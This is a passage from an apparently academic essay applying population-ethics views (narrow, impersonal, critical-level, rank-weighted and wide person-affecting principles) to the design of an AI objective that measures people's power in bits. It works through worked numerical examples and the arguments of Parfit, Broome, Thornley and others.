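A system that followed the pairwise rule anyway could harm someone without benefiting anyone. Suppose that none of the three has been conceived, the system currently plans X, and someone alive now loses 0.1 bits each time the plan changes. The system would move to Y for the sake of b, then to Z for the sake of c, and then back to X for the sake of a, because each move counts as a gain of one bit and a loss of only 0.1. It would end up with its original plan, and the person alive now would have lost 0.3 bits.

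The designer therefore has to add something. One possibility is to fix a reference outcome and score every option by how much it changes people's power relative to that outcome. This gives each option a number, but the best option then depends on the reference. It is Y if the reference is X, Z if the reference is Y, and X if the reference is Z.

Another possibility is to assess all the options together. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, suggests borrowing Condorcet methods from voting theory, where the same structure arises when majorities prefer one candidate to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Pummer mentions a rule of this kind, which permits the option that loses by the least when every option loses to some other. He also considers treating the reasons against all three options as equally strong, or allowing all three because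 the reasons in favour of each are strong enough. All of these seem reasonable for X, Y and Z, which differ only in who gets what. But in the variant with End, not every option loses to some other, because End loses to none.

Under a rule of this kind, the value of an option depends on the alternatives. Unlike Heitzig and Potham's P, the term therefore cannot serve directly as a reward signal attached to states of the world. Thomas adds that standard expected utility theory presupposes a consistent ranking of options, which this rule does not provide, so the theory's usual way of handling risk doesn't carry over straightforwardly either.

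### Accepting the verdict on later people

Even in a simple choice between two options, the narrow term leads to a conclusion that many people reject. It places no value on later people having 4 bits rather than 2 if different people would exist under each option. Present people also lose something under Save, so a system that follows the term must choose Spend. Thomas describes the corresponding conclusion for welfare, that we ought to leave later people with lives that are only slightly good, because a present person would have a complaint about any sacrifice and nobody would have a complaint if we made none.

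David Boonin accepts that such choices are permissible and defends this view at length in *The Non-Identity Problem and the Ethics of Future People* (2014). Thornley cites eight philosophers, including Boonin and Roberts, who have accepted similar verdicts. Boonin argues that the conclusion seems wrong because, in ordinary life, someone whose actions leave people badly off has usually made them worse off than they would have been. He thinks we find it hard to keep in mind that this is not so in non-identity cases, and therefore see wrongdoing where there is none. The encyclopedia's objection is that people who know Parfit's argument well and have the distinction clearly in mind still judge depletion to be wrong. This seems a fair reply, though it doesn't rule out that the habit of judging this way persists even in people who understand the distinction.

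Boonin means to defend creating a person with a worse life only if that life is still worth living. In *The Morality of Creating Lives Not Worth Living*, Risberg argues that Boonin's reasoning would also permit creating a person whose life is not worth living when we could have created a different person with a very good one. David Heyd accepts something close to this conclusion. He holds that we cannot meaningfully compare existing with never existing, so creating someone cannot be worse for that person however bad the life is.

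Heyd points out that many choices with bad effects on people who would not otherwise exist also affect other people. Someone who buries broken glass in a wood before conceiving a child may injure a neighbour's child, who would have existed anyway. Similarly, if a system lets public institutions decay, many of the people who lose power in the first few decades would have been born anyway. The narrow term therefore gives later people some protection, but how much depends on how many of them exist only because of the system's choices.

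Roberts tries to show that the choice does make later people worse off. The argument starts from the point that any particular later person is very unlikely to exist whatever we choose. Suppose a child, Harry, is born into slavery because his parents agreed to sell their child at birth. Just before they decided, his chance of existing was about equally small with or without the contract, since nobody could predict exactly when and how they would conceive. His life is better if he is born free, so his expected welfare is higher without the contract.

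To apply this to power, suppose that any particular later person has a one-in-a-billion chance of being born under either Spend or Save. That person's expected power is then 2 billionths of a bit under Spend and 4 billionths under Save, which looks like a person-affecting reason for Save. But Grow has three times as many births, and if that triples each person's chance of being born, expected power per possible person rises to 9 billionths. A designer who added up these figures over all possible people would get the later generation's total power, which is 8 bits under Spend, 16 under Save and 36 under Grow, and so would prefer the crowded world. Roberts can resist this step because she gives no weight to missing out on existence, but the designer would have to build that restriction into the calculation.

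### Reasons that require and reasons that permit

Pummer tries to reach a better verdict while keeping the idea that wrongness depends on how an act affects particular people. He distinguishes requiring reasons, which count towards making an act obligatory, from permitting reasons, which can only make it permissible. If you could stop a boulder from killing a stranger by putting your legs in its path, you would have a requiring reason to do so. Losing your legs would give you a permitting reason not to, which may be strong enough to make either choice permissible.

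Pummer applies the distinction between requiring and permitting reasons to the contents of a life. Any suffering in a life gives us a requiring reason not to create it, even if the life as a whole is well worth living. The happiness in it gives us a permitting reason to create it, not a requiring one, and only to the extent that there is more happiness than under the alternative.

Suppose we can create Amy, with 60 years of happiness and 6 months of suffering, or Bobby, with 60 years of happiness and no suffering, or no one. Amy's suffering gives us a requiring reason not to create her. If the only alternative were to create no one, her 60 happy years would be enough to permit creating her. But they don't permit us to create her instead of Bobby, because he would have just as many. So it is wrong to create Amy, even though she would have no complaint about her life overall and we could permissibly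 have created no one.

However, if neither life contains any suffering and the only difference is that Amy would have 40 happy years and Bobby 60, Pummer accepts that we may create either. He doubts the intuition that creating Amy would be wrong, because we can hardly imagine a life without any boredom, pain or frustration. If Amy and Bobby would suffer equally but Bobby would be happier, he wants to say that creating Amy is wrong, so he adds a principle that happiness can weaken or cancel the requiring reason that comes from suffering.

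This solution helps less with an empowerment objective than with welfare. Having 2 bits instead of 4 is more like having fewer happy years than having extra months of suffering. If only power counts, Pummer's view would give the system no requiring reason to choose Save for the sake of later people, and the loss of one bit by each present person would count against Save. The view does supply a reason if people with few options are often frustrated or in pain, but a count of attainable outcomes doesn't measure this, so the designer would need a second measure of how much later people suffer. Pummer is sceptical of the shortcut of saying that people have a complaint if they fall below some standard of happiness.

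### Relying on duties to people already alive

One can also try to avoid the non-identity problem, without solving it, by finding duties to existing people that would require roughly the same policies as duties to later generations. The argument is that people have a strong interest in being able to choose whether to raise a child with good prospects, even if they never have children. Depriving them of this choice therefore harms them in the ordinary sense.

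The argument then works backwards through overlapping generations. Suppose a policy makes life better until some distant generation, whose members can no longer give their children a good chance of carrying out all their most important projects. Because they lack this important ability, the members of that generation do not have fully flourishing lives. Their parents were therefore unable to raise fully flourishing children, so the parents lacked the same ability, and so did the grandparents. The chain leads back to children who are alive now and who would have existed whichever policy we chose.

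This fits an empowerment objective well, because being able to raise a child who has many options is itself one of a person's options. In the test case, a designer who gives present people 4 bits under Spend may have forgotten to check whether all 16 of their outcomes are still available. If 8 of those outcomes depend on the next generation having good prospects, present people have only 3 bits under Spend, and it ties with Save. If 12 do, present people have 2 bits, and Save wins by 4.

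But the chain keeps its full strength only because the argument uses an all-or-nothing standard, under which a life that lacks one important ability is not *fully* flourishing, however good it is otherwise. Power comes in degrees, so if each person alive now loses only one outcome out of 16, each loses about 0.09 bits, much less than the whole bit lost under Save. Under the argument, large enough benefits to present people can also outweigh the lost ability. Whether the argument would lead a system to protect distant generations therefore depends on how many present options depend on those generations, which is an empirical question.

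### Thornley's dilemma

Thornley's *A Non-Identity Dilemma* argues against every person-affecting view, defined here as any view on which we may but need not create people who would have good lives, other things being equal. The argument starts with a choice between creating Amy at welfare 1 and creating Bobby at welfare 100. Narrow views permit either choice, and wide views require us to create Bobby.

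For narrow views, Thornley adds the option of creating both of them at welfare 10:

| Option | Amy | Bobby |
|---|---|---|
| Amy alone | 1 | does not exist |
| Bobby alone | does not exist | 100 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

If creating Amy alone is still permissible, we may do so even though creating both would be better for her, would add only a person with a good life, and would leave the two equally well off. If creating both is permissible, we may create Amy with a mediocre life by reducing Bobby's welfare from 100 to 10. This lowers the total from 100 to 20, so even total utilitarianism forbids it, though people often criticize that view for sacrificing some individuals to create more. If only creating Bobby alone is permissible, then adding the option of creating both has made it wrong to create Amy alone, even though creating both is itself wrong.

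Thornley compares this last possibility to a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who chose apple pie over blueberry, then switched to blueberry when the waiter mentioned there was also cherry. One might defend this kind of switch by saying that creating Amy at 1 harms her once we can create her at 10. Thornley answers that creating Bobby alone is no better for Amy, who then has no life at all, so her complaint would have backfired.

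The pairwise term runs into the same difficulty. If these numbers are amounts of power, Bobby alone beats having both people by 90, having both beats Amy alone by 9, and Amy alone ties with Bobby alone. A designer could repair the term by choosing the option that loses no comparison, which is Bobby alone. But then an option the system rejects can change its choice between the others. A philosopher might accept this, but it is more serious for a system that searches for its own options, because its decision could depend on which bad plans it happened to consider.

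Thornley's objection to wide views concerns choices made in sequence. Suppose that pulling a left lever creates Amy at welfare 1, and pulling a right lever prevents Bobby from being created at welfare 100. If the levers are tied together, we have to pull both or neither, and a wide view forbids pulling both. If tying them makes no moral difference, it is also wrong to pull the left lever and then the right one. And if past choices make no difference, it is wrong to pull the right lever even if we never created Amy. But that means we must create Bobby, and every person-affecting view denies that we must. So a supporter of a wide view has to say that permissibility depends on whether the levers are tied together or on what we did earlier.

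One answer, which Risberg suggested, is that tying the levers matters because it removes the options of creating both people and creating neither. Thornley replies that this would permit creating Amy alone whenever all four options are available at the press of a button, which goes against the spirit of wide views. Others might appeal to resolute choice, the policy of choosing a permissible long-term plan and keeping to it. Thornley finds this implausible here, because Amy already exists when we decide about Bobby, and nothing in Bobby's life depends on whether we created her.

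Resolute choice may be easier for software than for people, since a developer can have the system evaluate whole plans and carry out the one it selects. The developer would have to decide what happens when a new system takes over partway through a plan. On a wide view that makes past choices relevant, the new system would need information about which people its predecessor's decisions had brought into existence and who could have existed instead.

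## Ranking outcomes regardless of who exists: the impersonal term

An impersonal term ranks outcomes only by how much power people have in each, so it needs no record of who could have existed instead. Parfit stated this idea for welfare as the Same Number Quality Claim, or Q. Under Q, if the same number of people would ever live in either of two outcomes, the one with the lower quality of life is worse. Applied to power, Q ranks the outcome in which people have less power as worse, again provided that the number of people is the same.

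### Same-number choices

Q is easy to apply when everyone in one outcome has more power than everyone in the other. Otherwise, a designer can order each group from least to most powerful and compare the groups position by position. Suppose two people would have 2 and 5 bits under one plan, and two others would have 6 and 3 bits under another. Ordered, the second pair has 3 and 6 bits, so it is ahead at both positions. Axioms P1 and P2 together imply that the second pair ranks higher, because it doesn't matter who occupies a position and more power at any position is an improvement. *Escaping the repugnant conclusion* (Asheim and Zuber, 2014) uses the same test for welfare. When each group is ahead at some position, the ranking depends on how strongly the objective prioritizes people with little power. With ξ = 1, two people with 3 bits each outrank a pair with 1 and 6 bits, although the second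 pair has the higher total.

An anonymous maximizing objective therefore avoids the non-identity problem in same-number choices. It ranks Save above Spend for the same reason it would if the same eight people were going to live either way. Anonymity also provides the defence that was missing for the system that kept a score for "person 417", because the objective compares places in the population rather than individuals.

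Parfit tests this attitude with two medical programmes, only one of which can be funded. Pregnancy testing would find pregnant women with a condition that will disable their child unless they receive a simple treatment. Preconception testing would find women with a condition that causes the same disability in any child they conceive but disappears within two months, so doctors would advise them to wait. Either programme would prevent 1,000 cases a year. Cancelling pregnancy testing would be worse for 1,000 particular children, but the children born with the disability because preconception testing was cancelled would otherwise never have existed.

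Parfit judges the two programmes equally worthwhile and calls this attitude the No-Difference View. An anonymous objective also ranks them equally, but a narrow term would rank pregnancy testing higher even if preconception testing prevented ten times as many cases. Parfit's evidence that others share his judgement is informal. He knew some people who rejected it and more who accepted it.

Q has the uncomfortable implication that it would sometimes have been better if other people had existed instead of those who do. When a British politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies, a middle-aged man whose mother had been 14 when he was born wrote angrily to *The Times* that it was outrageous to imply that he should not exist. Parfit accepts that it would have been better if the man's mother had waited, but denies that this makes the man's existence bad or means that he ought to regret it.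 A designer can likewise accept a low score for the world after Spend without treating it as a judgement against the people who live in it.

Several principles imply Q but conflict in different-number choices, which Q does not cover. Parfit used the name Theory X for whichever principle, or set of principles, we ought to accept.

### Total power and the repugnant conclusion

The simplest extension of Q adds up everyone's power. Without discounting, Grow has 48 bits in total, Save 28, Spend 24 and End 16.

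A million people with 10 bits each, enough to choose among 1,024 outcomes, have 10 million bits in total. Slightly more than 100 million people with 0.1 bits each have more. On Heitzig and Potham's measure, someone with 0.1 bits might be sure of attaining one outcome and have about a 27% chance of attaining a second. Ranking populations by total bits therefore puts a vast population with almost no choice above a much smaller one with a great deal of choice. This is the repugnant conclusion, which Parfit formulated for lives barely worth living. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) notes that the same problem affects an AI objective of maximizing total wellbeing.

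Protecting the least powerful makes the problem worse. If we count every possible person, someone who exists adds 1 − 2^(−I) more than someone who doesn't, which is always less than 1. A person with 10 bits adds 0.999 and a person with 0.1 bits adds 0.067, so 15 million people with 0.1 bits each are enough to outrank the million with 10 bits each.

### Average power

Dividing the total by the number of people removes the reward for adding people. The average is 4 bits under End, 3.5 under Save, and 3 under both Spend and Grow. An averaging system would therefore choose End, because adding a later generation under any other option would lower the average or take too much from present people.

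Asheim and Zuber point out that average utilitarianism leads to a reverse repugnant conclusion. Under this view, a billion people with 10 bits each would be worse than a single person with 10.01 bits.

Under the average, the value of adding a person also depends on people whom the addition does not affect. Suppose ten people have 10 bits each. Adding one person with 0 bits lowers the average to 9.1, and adding ten people with 5 bits each lowers it to 7.5. The rule therefore ranks creating one person with no choice above creating ten who can each choose among 32 outcomes.

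### Repairing the formula with a critical level

Axiom P4 sets the constant to zero, but a different value can create a critical level, c, which separates newcomers who improve an outcome from those who worsen it. The economists Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson developed this kind of rule for welfare and gave it an axiomatic basis.

Heitzig and Potham's formula needs only a small change. With ξ = 1, it in effect gives each person a score of −2^(−I). The repair adds a constant:

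score of a person = 2^(−c) − 2^(−I)

Someone with c bits now scores 0, the same as someone who never exists. The designer adds up the scores in each generation, discounts the later generation by γ, and prefers the option with the highest total. Under Save with c = 2, for example, each of the four people alive now has 3 bits and scores ¼ − ⅛ = 0.125, for a sum of 0.5. Each of the four later people has 4 bits and scores 0.1875, for a sum of 0.75, or 0.675 after discounting with γ = 0.9. The total is 1.175.

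| Critical level | Spend | Save | Grow | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 6.45 | 6.875 | 12.95 | 3.75 |
| 2 bits | 0.75 | 1.175 | 1.85 | 0.75 |
| 3 bits | −0.2 | 0.225 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Infinite (original formula) | −1.15 | −0.725 | −1.85 | −0.25 |

As c grows, 2^(−c) approaches 0, so the original formula in effect sets the critical level at infinity and counts every person with finite power as a loss. A critical level of 0 gives the same ranking as the roster of every possible person. The roster that favoured an empty world and the one that favoured a crowded world therefore correspond to the highest and lowest critical levels.

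With this repair, axioms P4 and T4 no longer hold, because each all-powerful newcomer adds 2^(−c) to the total. The designer also has to drop the final logarithm, because the total can now be zero or negative. The scores are therefore not in bits, and the system cannot maximize softly by raising the sum to a power. It could instead make each option's probability proportional to an exponential of its score. The parameter η has to stay at 1, because other powers of a negative number may not be real. But the total still adds up period by period, so it can serve as a reward signal.

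Save beats Spend by 0.425 whatever the critical level c is, because both options contain eight people. But Grow is best if c is below about 2.68 bits, and End is best if c is above about 2.92. Save is best only in the quarter of a bit between them, which includes a critical level of seven outcomes but not six or eight. Heitzig and Potham's other axioms don't determine which critical level the designer should choose.

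According to Asheim and Zuber, the standard objection to critical levels is a dilemma. If the critical level is the point at which a life is just worth living, the repugnant conclusion follows. If it is higher, the Very Sadistic Conclusion follows, which is that for any population with terrible lives, some population with lives worth living is even worse. Power never falls below zero, so the nearest equivalent compares people with no choice to people with some. With c = 2, someone with 0 bits scores −0.75 and someone with three outcomes scores about −0.083. Ten people with three outcomes each therefore count as worse than one person with no choice.

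A positive critical level also allows a milder repugnant conclusion. With c = 2, no one can score more than 0.25, and someone with five outcomes scores 0.05. Six such people together therefore outrank one person with unlimited power.

### Weighting people by rank

These conclusions arise because enough people at one level can outweigh anything else. Asheim and Zuber propose a rule that limits how much people at one level can add together. The rule orders everyone from worst off to best off, then multiplies the first person's score by a factor w between 0 and 1, the second person's by w², the third's by w³, and so on. With w = 0.9, the weights add up to less than 9 however many people there are. If we score people by their bits, with a critical level of 0, a population of any size in which everyone has 0.1 bits totals less than 0.9, while a population of one person with 10 bits totals 9.

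The rule is attractive in depletion cases. An ordinary discount factor gives later people less weight even when they have the least. Under Spend, rank weighting puts the later people first, because they have 2 bits and present people have 4.

But a suitable w is hard to find for a large population. With w = 0.9, the 44 least powerful people carry 99% of the available weight, even in a country of millions. As w approaches 1, the rule approaches the critical-level rule, and as w approaches 0, it gives absolute priority to the worst off. A later paper, Asheim and Zuber's *Rank-discounting as a resolution to a dilemma in population ethics*, presents the rule as a middle way between dictatorship by one worst-off person and dictatorship by many better-off people. If the weights added up to a billion instead of 9, most people in a large country would count, but about 106 million people with 0.1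 bits each would again outrank a million with 10.

Adding a person at the critical level is no longer neutral either, because it lowers the weights of more powerful people. With rank weights, c = 2 and no time discount, End scores 0.58 and Spend 0.38, although the two tie without rank weights. The rule is also awkward to use as a reward signal, since a person's weight depends on everyone else who will ever live. Asheim and Zuber left risk to separate work.

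Spears and Budolfson prove in *Repugnant conclusions* that, on several more inclusive definitions of the repugnant conclusion, any plausible ranking implies some instance of it. They conclude that escaping it should not be a core goal of population ethics. Rank weighting does avoid the conclusion in its original form, but if they are right, this is a weak reason to accept rank weighting's drawbacks.

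### How many people each rule would create

Asheim and Zuber also consider how many people it would be best to create with a fixed stock of resources, which economists call the genesis problem. An AI system would rarely face this choice so directly, but the answers show what each rule favours. Suppose the stock is enough for 1,024 outcomes in total, and the system can divide them equally among any number of people.

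| Rule | Number of people | Power of each |
|---|---|---|
| Total bits | about 377 | 1.4 bits |
| Average bits | 1 | 10 bits |
| Critical level of 0 bits | 512 | 1 bit |
| Critical level of 2 bits | 128 | 3 bits |
| Critical level of 3 bits | 64 | 4 bits |
| Critical level of 2 bits, rank weights with w = 0.9 | about 30 | 5.1 bits |
| Original formula | 0 | – |

With the repaired formula, each person in the best population always has one bit more than the critical level, unless the formula protects the least powerful more strongly. Stronger protection reduces this margin to about 0.8 bits with ξ = 2, and towards zero as ξ grows.

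The results depend on the assumption that outcomes are proportional to resources. Heitzig and Potham suggest that bits may be proportional to money, if people can pay others to make independent choices on their behalf. In that case the total number of bits is the same for every population size, so maximizing it would not favor any size.

### Broome on neutrality about adding people

Many people would reject ranking outcomes this way because they share Narveson's neutrality about making happy people. In *Climate Change and Population Ethics*, Broome calls this the intuition of neutrality and points out that it applies across a wide range of wellbeing, not just at one exact level. He finds the intuition very attractive but argues that we have to give it up as a claim about goodness.

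His first argument shows that "neutral" cannot mean "equally good" across a range of levels. If adding someone with 3 bits and adding someone with 5 bits were each exactly as good as adding nobody, they would be as good as each other. But adding the person with 5 bits is better, since the two outcomes contain the same number of people and are otherwise the same. So if neutrality means equal goodness, at most one level can be neutral, and that is a critical level.

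One can instead say that the outcomes are incommensurate, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Broome replies that neutrality then becomes "greedy". Suppose a man has 4 bits, and we add a woman with 2 bits, which is within the neutral range, so the result is not worse than before. Now suppose that he loses one bit and she gains two, leaving them with 3 and 4 bits. This is an improvement, so the final outcome is still not worse than the original. Yet he has lost half of his options, and the supposedly neutral addition of the woman has cancelled out that loss.

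Broome's practical example is climate change. He cites an estimate that it could cause around 7 million deaths a year by 2100 on a pessimistic scenario. Climate change will also alter the size of the population, probably by a lot, since every additional person may have descendants. If that change is greedily neutral, it may cancel out the badness of the deaths, and we would have to call climate change neutral overall, which Broome finds absurd.

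The same thing can happen in an empowerment objective. A designer could represent a neutral range by ranking one option above another only if it scores higher at every critical level in the range. With a range from 2 to 3 bits, Save still ranks above Spend, but the objective cannot rank Save, Grow and End against one another. Suppose Grow left present people with 2 bits each instead of 3. They would have a quarter as many outcomes as under End, but the objective still could not rank Grow below End, because Grow adds twelve people.

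Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the intuition of neutrality*, defends the incommensurate reading and argues that its greediness is not unacceptable. This may be tolerable for a philosopher who only wants to describe which outcomes are better than others. But a system that has to act needs some other way to choose, because the ranking gives less guidance the more two plans differ in population.

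### People as containers for power

A common complaint about impersonal views is that they treat people as containers, who matter only because they hold power. The total rises whether we give more power to an existing person or create a new one to hold it. This objection doesn't seem strong in same-number choices, where the designer can reply that later people will exist anyway and should have more options. Steele, in *Neutrality and longtermism*, credits Frick and Nebel with a compelling account of such reasons. On this account, our reasons to give people welfare apply only if those people exist, so they aren't reasons to create people to receive it.

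The objection is stronger when the number of people can change, especially when people can die. Suppose the designer applies the repaired formula to whoever is alive in each period, with c = 2. Someone with 1 bit then scores −0.25 in every period, so the total rises if that person dies. Replacing someone who has 3 bits with a newcomer who has 4 would also count as an improvement.

A possible remedy uses Broome's distinction between the population at a time and the timeless population, which contains everyone who ever lives. Killing someone does not remove them from the timeless population, so the designer can apply the critical level once to each whole life and count the years lost to an early death at 0 bits. An early death can then only lower the score of the person who dies.

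One can also object to End without assigning value to each later person. *On the survival of humanity* (2017) contrasts a reason to maximize the number of happy lives with a response to the final value of humanity itself. A designer might represent the second idea with a fixed bonus for any option under which humanity continues. With c = 3, a bonus of more than 0.025 would put Save ahead of End. But the bonus only rewards survival and doesn't settle how many people there should be. If a system left present people with 4 bits each and arranged for a single later person with 3 bits, the score would be 0.25 plus the bonus, still higher than Save.

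### Rewards for managing births

The repaired formula can give a system a reason to influence how many children people have. With c = 2, each additional later person with 3 bits adds 0.1125 after discounting, while raising someone alive now from 3 bits to 4 adds only 0.0625. With c = 3, preventing the birth of a person who would have 2 bits adds 0.1125. The incentive disappears only for people who would have exactly the critical amount of power.

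A defender can reply that interfering with births takes options away from parents, which the objective counts as a loss, but this protects parents only weakly. If someone with 16 outcomes loses one, the score falls by about 0.004. Even halving one parent's options from 16 to 8 would lower the score by only 0.0625, which is less than the gain from one additional child under c = 2.

A better reply is that any complete ranking of outcomes must assign some value to births. If Broome is right that there is at most one neutral level, the designer can't remove the incentive by leaving births out of the calculation. He doesn't think discounting is a way out either, although it would make distant population effects count for very little. He finds it incredible that wellbeing should matter less because it comes later, and notes that the difficulty comes from changes in population, not from the passage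 of time.

Broome allows that the intuition of neutrality may still hold as a claim about what we ought to do. Even if having a child would make the world better, a couple might do nothing wrong by not having one. He suggests that we may similarly be entitled to ignore the goodness or badness of large population changes. A developer who takes this view can keep the impersonal ranking, which still places Grow above Save when c = 2, but needs a separate rule to stop the system from promoting births to raise its score.

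## Counting existence as a benefit: the wide person-affecting term

An impersonal term ranks Save above Spend by treating power as valuable whoever has it, so it can be criticized for treating people as mere containers for power. The wide term is meant to give the same ranking by counting benefits to people. Parfit proposed the impersonal principle Q in 1984 but later moved to the wide approach. In his 2017 paper, he called it "a bad mistake" to have suggested that non-identity cases call for impersonal principles. He submitted the paper without a conclusion the day before he died, so parts of the theory are only sketched.

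### How existence can benefit someone

Many people deny that existence can benefit anyone. They argue that an outcome benefits us only if the alternative would have been worse for us. Never existing would not have been worse for us, since there would have been nobody for it to be worse for, so they conclude that existence did not benefit us.

Parfit rejects the first step. He thinks a benefit can be intrinsic, meaning good for a person in itself and not only by comparison with something else. Having friends, for example, is better than having none, but it is also good for us in itself. Similarly, a good life can be good for the person who lives it, even though that person would not have been worse off if they had never existed. Following the philosopher Jeff McMahan, Parfit calls this an existential benefit.

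The idea is easier to accept for bad lives. Suppose Sam will either have fifty years of suffering or never exist. It would clearly be worse if he existed, but we can't say he would otherwise have been better off, because there would have been no Sam. Parfit's explanation is that Sam's life would be bad for him and his non-existence would not. He compares this with killing someone, which harms them because the rest of their life would have been good, even though being dead is not a way of being badly off.

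Parfit then argues that if existence can harm Sam, it must also be able to benefit someone whose life is happy. He thinks defenders of the procreation asymmetry can at most claim that our reasons not to harm people are stronger than our reasons to benefit them. He seems right that existence can be a benefit, but someone could accept this and still deny that the benefit is a reason to create anyone, because nobody goes without it if we don't. Parfit answers that the people we create would have reasons to be grateful. He grants that it may matter more to avoid giving people reasons for regret, but considers this a difference of degree.

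On this view, Spend may well benefit the later people who live under it. The objection to Spend is that it benefits them less than Save would have benefited four other people. Parfit supports this kind of objection with two cases. Any child that Sarah conceives will have a disease and die at 40. Clare's child will also die at 40 if she conceives now, but if she waits two months she will have a different child, who will live to 80. Either woman's child would have a life worth living, and if Clare doesn't wait, she treats her child exactly as Sarah treats hers. Yet most of us think that only Clare would act wrongly, so the explanation must involve the other child she could have had. Likewise, to judge a system that leaves later people with 2 bits each, we need to know both what it did to them and whether it could have given other people more.

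### The wide principles

According to Parfit's general Wide Principle, one outcome is in one way worse than another if it benefits people less. An outcome can benefit people more as a group or individually, so he distinguishes three versions:

- Under the Wide Collective Principle, an outcome is in one way better if it gives people a greater total sum of benefits.
- Under the Wide Individual Principle, an outcome is in one way better if it benefits each person more.
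- Under the Wide Dual Principle, an outcome is in one way better if it benefits people more together, and in another way better if it benefits each person more.

The versions agree in same-number choices if everyone within each outcome is equally well off, which Parfit assumes for simplicity. Save gives later people 16 bits in total, or 4 each, while Spend gives them 8 in total, or 2 each.

Wide principles also avoid the circle that trapped the narrow term. In the example with options X, Y and Z, each option contains one person with 2 bits and one with 1 bit, so all three are equally good. Parfit adds a case in which the narrow comparison goes wrong more plainly:

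| Outcome | Mary | Kate | Ruth | Jill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | lives to 70 | lives to 50 | never exists | never exists |
| E | never exists | lives to 60 | lives to 25 | never exists |
| F | never exists | never exists | lives to 30 | lives to 10 |

Only Kate exists in both D and E, and she lives longer in E. Only Ruth exists in both E and F, and she lives longer in F. The narrow comparison therefore ranks E above D and F above E, although the two people in D live a total of 120 years and the two in F only 40. The wide principles rank D first and F last.

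Much of the paper is a reply to Larry Temkin, whose *Rethinking the Good* argues that "better than" often fails to produce a consistent ranking. Parfit reports Temkin's suggestion that a narrow view could avoid the circular ranking if the value of outcomes depended on the alternatives. If only X and Y were available, X would be worse, but if all three outcomes were available, they would be equally good. Parfit replies that how good an outcome is can't depend on the alternatives. Saving ten lives is better than saving five, whether or not anyone can save them. But he thinks what we ought to do can depend on the alternatives. We need not risk our lives to save one stranger, but if we take the risk and could save two strangers instead of one, it would be wrong to save only one.

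Parfit's side of this dispute suits an objective function better, because a system can then score each outcome once.

Some people accept existential benefits but give them less weight than gains to people who would exist anyway. Parfit calls this the Two-Tier View and points out that it brings back the circle. Suppose existential benefits have half weight. In the move from X to Y, b gains 1 bit, a's 2 bits disappear, and c appears with 1 bit. The net existential loss of 1 bit counts as half a bit, so Y is better than X by half a bit. By the same calculation, Z is better than Y and X is better than Z. A designer could avoid the circle by giving everyone born after a fixed date half weight in every comparison, but that would be a form of discounting.

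### The level at which existence is no benefit

To turn a wide principle into a term in the objective, the designer must choose the amount of power at which existing is neither a benefit nor a harm. In Parfit's examples, the corresponding level is zero wellbeing, below which lives are not worth living. Zero power, however, means only that a person has no choice. Heitzig and Potham assume that every state of the world fulfils at least one of a person's possible goals, which ensures that nobody who exists falls below zero power.

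The formulas don't give a single value for the absence of a person. If someone who never exists has no possible goals, the sum over goals is empty, and its logarithm is minus infinity. But leaving the person out of the aggregate P has the same effect as adding someone with infinite power, because of axiom P4. A score of 0 bits lies between these extremes, but none of the axioms requires it. A designer who equates "no person" with "no power" is making the value judgement that a life without any choice is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it.

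That judgement can be wrong in either direction. Babies and people with severe dementia can control very little, but many of them seem to enjoy being alive. A patient who can choose among eight treatments has 3 bits, even if every treatment leaves her in constant pain, and Sam could have 5 bits and still suffer for fifty years. The measure has to count such outcomes because Heitzig and Potham's assumption covers every state of the world, including states that nobody would want.

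Power alone therefore cannot show that a life is worth having. The designer could add a separate measure of welfare, or estimate how much power people usually need for their lives to go well. Such an estimate may work for large populations, but it will be wrong for some individuals and is likely to vary between societies.

### Adding up the benefits

The collective version is easy to calculate. We add the bits of people alive now to the benefits of the people the choice creates, counting only the bits above the no-benefit level z and discounting by γ = 0.9:

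score = sum of present people's bits + 0.9 × sum of (later person's bits − z)

Under Save with z = 0, for example, present people have 12 bits and later people have 16, so the score is 12 + 0.9 × 16 = 26.4.

| No-benefit level | Spend | Save | Grow | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 23.2 | 26.4 | 44.4 | 16 |
| 3 bits | 12.4 | 15.6 | 12 | 16 |

Save beats Spend by 3.2 at every level, because both options create four people. But Grow ranks first if the level is below 2.5 bits, and End ranks first if it is above about 2.89 bits. Save ranks first only between those two values, a range that includes the levels for six and seven outcomes.

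Parfit would object strongly to ranking End first. His paper opens with a case in which everyone could live for a thousand years if they had no children, so that history would end with them. He thinks this would probably be very much worse than humanity's survival, because the longer lives would be much less good for us than survival would be for very many future people. The first row is consistent with his view, but in the second row the people created under Grow have exactly 3 bits and get no benefit from existing.

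The wide term ranks the options in the same order as an impersonal total with a critical level. The impersonal total also subtracts the level from the four people alive now, but with a level of 3 bits this lowers every option by 12 bits and leaves the order unchanged. The two terms differ only in the reason for favouring Save, which is that the world then contains more power on the impersonal term, and that Save does more good for the people who live under it on the wide term. It isn't obvious that this difference answers the complaint about containers, since the system would still make the same choices.

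The reasons do limit which numbers a designer can defend. A critical level is the point above which an extra person improves the world, and it can consistently be higher than the point at which life becomes good for that person. A no-benefit level can't be, because setting it at 3 bits implies that coming into existence harms anyone born with 2 bits. If we think such a person could have a good life, the level should be below 2 bits, and then Grow scores higher. Even at exactly 2 bits, Grow scores 22.8 and Save 19.2. A designer who chooses 3 bits only to discourage population growth has really adopted an impersonal critical level.

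The collective version thus gives a system a reason to create people. Thornley's dilemma therefore doesn't apply to it, since that dilemma concerns views on which we need not create people with good lives.

Parfit separates the question of which outcome is better from what we ought to do. Suppose that Jack is 70 and about to die. We can either give him one more year or cause Jane, who would live to 80, to exist later instead of Sally, who would live to 60. Choosing Jane gives the better outcome because she would live twenty years longer than Sally, but Parfit finds it fairly plausible that we ought to give Jack the extra year. A designer could likewise keep the wide ranking and add a rule that favours people alive now. However, Parfit warns that if each generation favours itself in this way, the quality of life may keep falling, and "we and our successors might together wreck the Earth".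 A system that operates for several generations could cause the same decline by choosing Spend each time.

### Benefits to each person

The individual principle favours smaller populations with more power each. Present people have 3 bits under both Save and Grow, so the comparison depends only on later generations. Grow gives later people 36 bits in total and 3 each, while Save gives them 16 in total and 4 each. The collective principle therefore favours Grow, and the individual principle favours Save.

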